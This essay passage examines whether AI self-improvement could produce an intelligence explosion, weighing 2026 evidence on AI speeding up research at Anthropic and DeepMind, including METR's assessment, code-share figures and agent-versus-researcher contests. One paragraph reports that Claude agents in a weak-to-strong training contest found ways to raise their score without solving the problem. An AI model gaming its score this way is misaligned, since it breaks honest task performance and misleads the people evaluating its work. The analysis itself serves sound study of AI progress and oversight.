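Like Naam, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that even if a machine is better at AI design than its makers, self-improvement may gradually die out as each improvement takes more effort. Naam's example left out how long each improvement takes. Suppose a team needs 12 months to double the quality of its AI software, its machine does the work ten times as fast, and each doubling gives the next machine twice the research output of the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if each is four times as hard as the one before, or one and a half times as hard.

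| Doubling | Team, if 4 times as hard | Machines, if 4 times as hard | Team, if 1.5 times as hard | Machines, if 1.5 times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 1.2 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2nd | 48 | 2.4 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 3rd | 192 | 4.8 | 27 | 0.7 |
| 4th | 768 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

The first machine is equally good in both cases, and passes the replacement test by a factor of ten. If the work gets four times as hard with each doubling, the machines' lead over the team keeps growing while their own progress slows down. The first doubling takes about five weeks, and the eighth takes nearly 13 years. If the work gets only one and a half times as hard, each doubling takes less time than the last. So even if a machine decisively outperformed its makers, we would still need to know how quickly the work was getting harder to tell whether it was about to start an intelligence explosion.

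In the faster case, the arithmetic implies that infinitely many doublings would be over in 4.8 months. This is impossible for real machines, because somebody has to train and test each new model, and that takes time however good the design is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the "generation time", and shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes three months, growth can still be very fast, but quality will be finite at every date. For example, a model might double in quality in the first three months, quadruple in the next three and improve eightfold in the three after that, which would make it 64 times as good after nine months.

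The generation time would be much longer for augmented humans. An engineer with an implant might design a better one in a week, but surgeons would then have to test it on patients, which could take years.

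## What AI systems now contribute to building their successors

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, so their records come closer than any laboratory study to comparing a machine with the team that built it. But researchers still work alongside the models, so almost all the measurements bear on the addition test rather than the replacement test.

### Who writes the code

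Code is the easiest contribution to count. AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and later 75 per cent, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing 80 per cent of the company's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September 2026 it wrote more than 90 per cent, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the same filing, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

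The companies produced these figures themselves, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours testing each idea for a better model, and one idea in four works. The table shows how her hours change if AI writes all the code, first when she does the rest of the job as carefully as before, then when she hurries.

| | No AI | AI writes the code | AI writes the code and she hurries |
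|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea (hours) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Writing the code (hours) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewing the code (hours) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpreting the results (hours) | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Her total for each idea (hours) | 40 | 15 | 4 |
| Ideas tested in a 40-hour week | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Ideas that work | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |
| Useful results a week | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

If she stays careful, she gets 2.7 times as much done. A faster AI wouldn't help her further, because the slowest step is now interpreting the results, which she still does herself. If she hurries, which is tempting when trying an idea takes so little effort, she produces ten times as much code but only twice as many useful results. In both cases, the work stops if she leaves.

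According to the news site Tokenfeed, Anthropic said that its eightfold rise in code for the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstated the real increase in productivity. In an internal survey, 130 employees put the increase at about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If the third-quarter figure of 45 uses the same baseline, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, but nobody has suggested that the company's progress increased by that much.

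Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers had become. If everything except coding used to take half of an engineer's time and hasn't got faster, she can only double her output, even if coding now takes no time. So an eightfold rise suggests either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reader replied that a company can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, which would make much of the extra code worth very little.

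### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two or three full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

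METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

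The result depends a good deal on the method. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Faster growth on a benchmark index also doesn't show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Few people would credit the AI systems of early 2024 with nearly doubling the pace of research. METR therefore had to judge the causes separately. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other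 factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess. Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) That may be so, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even the benchmark result relies on private data. Mowshowitz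 points out that without Anthropic's unreleased models, one can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been a little lower. In August it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low,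 but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What the doubling implies for the addition test

METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with its own past rate, whereas the addition test compares the company with and without AI at the same time. We can convert the first comparison into the second using METR's guess about how much of the increase AI caused. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the company would have moved 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore made it about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise have been.

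Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and this is separate from the computing power for training that METR had considered. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

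(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI multiplies the researchers' labour by four, that alone speeds up software progress 2.1-fold. If the company also buys four times as much computing power for research, progress speeds up fourfold. Tadepalli finds that accounting for such purchases cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. In that case, without AI, Anthropic would still have moved at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and the addition test would give at most 1.33.

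Tadepalli is right to count the extra chips separately from AI's contribution, because a fair addition test gives the team the same chips with or without the machine. Someone might still credit AI on the grounds that the chips would have been of little use without it. It is harder to say what a fixed group of researchers could have done with all those chips and no AI.

### Twice the progress from ten times the labour

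In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power for training and because they improve their software. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
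2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to rise with the square of the desired speed-up. That means 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. After several months, the figure might be about 10.

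Cotra calls this very uncertain, and any of the steps could be wrong. If Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli expects, the researchers would have needed less help from AI to make the same progress.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, which is close to 10. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. AI has improved enormously since then, but there is no obvious reason people would now judge it better. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not automate research, because the sample was small, the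 questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to living through ten days for every one that passes for everyone else, which helps a researcher more than nine extra colleagues would. This describes augmented humans more than a machine that replaces them, and it resembles the intimate interface between humans and computers that Vinge described.

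Even a tenfold gain would be weak evidence that AI could pass the replacement test. AI could produce that gain by doing 90 per cent of the researchers' work in almost no time, while still needing them for the other 10 per cent.

### What Claude leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

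*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was at AL5.

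Claude rated its own contribution, so the same blind spot could affect both the investigation and the rating. It's also hard to know what 26 per cent of research means. If Claude leads all the routine tasks while people make the few decisions that determine whether the next model is any good, the company could still be far from replacing those people.

The lack of any AL5 work is better evidence about the replacement test than the 26 per cent figure, and METR's findings are consistent with it. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So by October 2026, Claude had clearly passed the addition test, but the people best placed to judge did not think it could replace the researchers.

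### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It adds that AI is automating some parts of the work but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

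We would expect this from the engineer's table if people still do the slow steps. AI had taken over much more of the work of writing the code than of directing the change.

On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. He also credited self-improvement with the faster release schedule but did not claim that the process ran by itself, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

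DeepMind's October finding and its chief's remarks may both be right, because AI can be a major factor in research even when the pace of progress is steady. Suppose research gets 50 per cent harder in a year, while new staff and chips let a company do only 20 per cent more of it. Without AI, progress would slow to 80 per cent of its old pace. If AI makes the whole operation 25 per cent more productive, progress continues at its old pace. The index would then show no acceleration, although the addition test would give 1.25.

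Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer evidence than was available for the report, because DeepMind released three more versions of Gemini 4 by 18 November, after Argon came out on 13 October. But the four releases may not represent four rounds of progress, since a company can make several models of different sizes and speeds from much the same research. DeepMind's report is the better evidence because it refers to a measured trend, while the press accounts of the interview don't include a figure for how much AI helped.

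It is harder to explain why METR found a doubling at Anthropic when DeepMind found no effect in its own work. Anthropic's models may be better at research, or its staff may use them more. The companies also used different indexes, and DeepMind assessed itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges down to 1.1, so part of the difference could come from the measurement.

### Agents against researchers

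A contest on a single research problem is closer to the replacement test, because the agents work without help from the people they are competing with. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. These agents progressed quickly and then stopped improving, while the people were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

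In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had scored higher than two human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The strong model normally ends up better than its teacher but worse than it would be if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the percentage of the gap between the teacher's performance and the performance with correct answers that a training method recovers. The human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week, as The Next Web also reports. The Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent after about 800 hours of combined work.

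The agents worked perhaps eight to ten times as many hours as the two researchers. This hardly matters for the replacement test, which compares budgets rather than hours, because 800 hours of an agent's time can cost no more than a few weeks of a researcher's. On this problem, a group of copies outperformed a very small team of specialists by a wide margin.

But people had chosen the problem, built the software the agents worked in and decided how to score them. The agents could therefore try one method after another and see immediately which was better. Some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which people had to notice and rule out. The agents were very good at raising their score, but when Anthropic tried their best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

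Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult moments from real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Research is largely a series of such choices. If Claude had a 64 per cent chance of matching the researcher at each of ten difficult moments, independently of the others, it would match all ten choices only about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation probably understates Claude's ability, because a researcher can recover from a poor choice, and some of the choices that differed from the researcher's may have been good ones. However, Claude was choosing only a single step in a project that someone else had started and brought to that point.

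Contests like these are becoming harder to arrange. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities important for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that comparing an agent with people on a task that takes an expert three months requires paying experts for three months, and by the time they finish there will be a newer agent.

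### Tasks with no answer to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they don't assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence, and they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

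The measurements above fit this view fairly well. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, and Lorica warns that it's unclear how far the trend applies to messier work. The agents that recovered 97 per cent of the gap had a score to aim at, and the mathematical projects of 2026 relied on proof checkers. If models have improved less at messier work, an index made up of tasks with clear answers will overstate how much better they have become at research as a whole.

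AI is also improving at open-ended work. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks its staff gave it reached 76 per cent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in choosing the next step is slower, but it is still an improvement. A gap can grow while both abilities improve, and the replacement test depends on whether the weaker one is good enough to keep a project going.

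Results in AI research are harder to check than results in mathematics, but easier to check than results in running a ministry. Engineers can check whether a training method lowers a model's error rate, although doing so at full size may take months and many chips. It's much harder to tell whether an improvement on today's benchmarks will matter for the next model, or which of three promising directions should get the company's chips for the next six months. If AI takes over all the work that is easy to check, people will spend more of their time on these other questions. A company would then report a rising share of automated work and a growing speed-up, but still need its researchers as much as ever.

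Kapoor and his co-authors disagree with those who expect full automation soon, mainly about whether these judgments need people. An AI that runs a thousand times as many small experiments might not need a senior researcher's instinct for which one to run. That would work only if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, and they weren't when the agents failed to improve Anthropic's production model.

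### Forecasts of full automation

Cotra warns that naively extrapolating the speed-up at Anthropic would lead to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The AI Futures Project had its superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 as well.

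Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for how much work Claude leads. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

The projected share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The projections here use only the two figures in the press reports and treat February's "less than 1 per cent" as 1 per cent. If the share rises in a straight line, Claude will lead half the work in February 2027 and all of it about a year later. If it follows an S-curve, in which the ratio of work Claude leads to work it doesn't lead grows by the same factor every month, Claude was already leading half the work in October 2026 and will lead 90 per cent by February 2027. Both projections are for AL4, at which a person still supervises. Fully autonomous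 work can't be projected this way because Anthropic's August estimate for it was zero, and a trend can't be extended from zero.

Experts have recently underestimated how much AI would accelerate progress. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, roughly doubling it. In early November the company said it might imminently meet that threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

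These are good reasons to expect the addition test to give larger and larger numbers, but weaker reasons to expect the people to become unnecessary on any particular date. In the engineer's table, the speed-up stops at 2.7 unless AI takes over some of the steps she still does. Anyone who extrapolates from past speed-ups is assuming that it will.

### A company without its researchers

In the notation of the two tests, rough estimates of J/T, an AI company's progress with AI divided by its progress without it, range from about 1 to 2. Nobody has estimated M, the progress the AI would make if all the human researchers left. M could be close to zero or more than half of the company's current progress, and Anthropic's benchmark scores would look the same in either case.

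T is also uncertain. It has been years since Anthropic's researchers worked without AI, so METR had to use the company's past to estimate what they would achieve without it today. If the researchers are out of practice at working without AI, losing it would slow them down by more than METR's figures imply.

A company could learn a good deal from a small trial comparing a group of researchers who use last year's models with copies of the newest model working without human help. Each side would have three months, the same fixed budget and the same records to improve the same mid-sized model, and an outside evaluator would test the results on tasks that neither side had seen. The trial should be long enough for the agents to get stuck if they are going to, and the evaluator should record when they do and what a person would have had to tell them. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several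 organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as the share of work that Claude leads, so people may soon be in a position to run such a trial.

Cost and the lack of close supervision are both reasons not to run the trial on a large scale. If agents spend three months improving AI models with nobody to ask, nobody is closely supervising them either. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep oversight of the process at Google, so DeepMind may never remove its researchers from it, even if its models could do the work without them.
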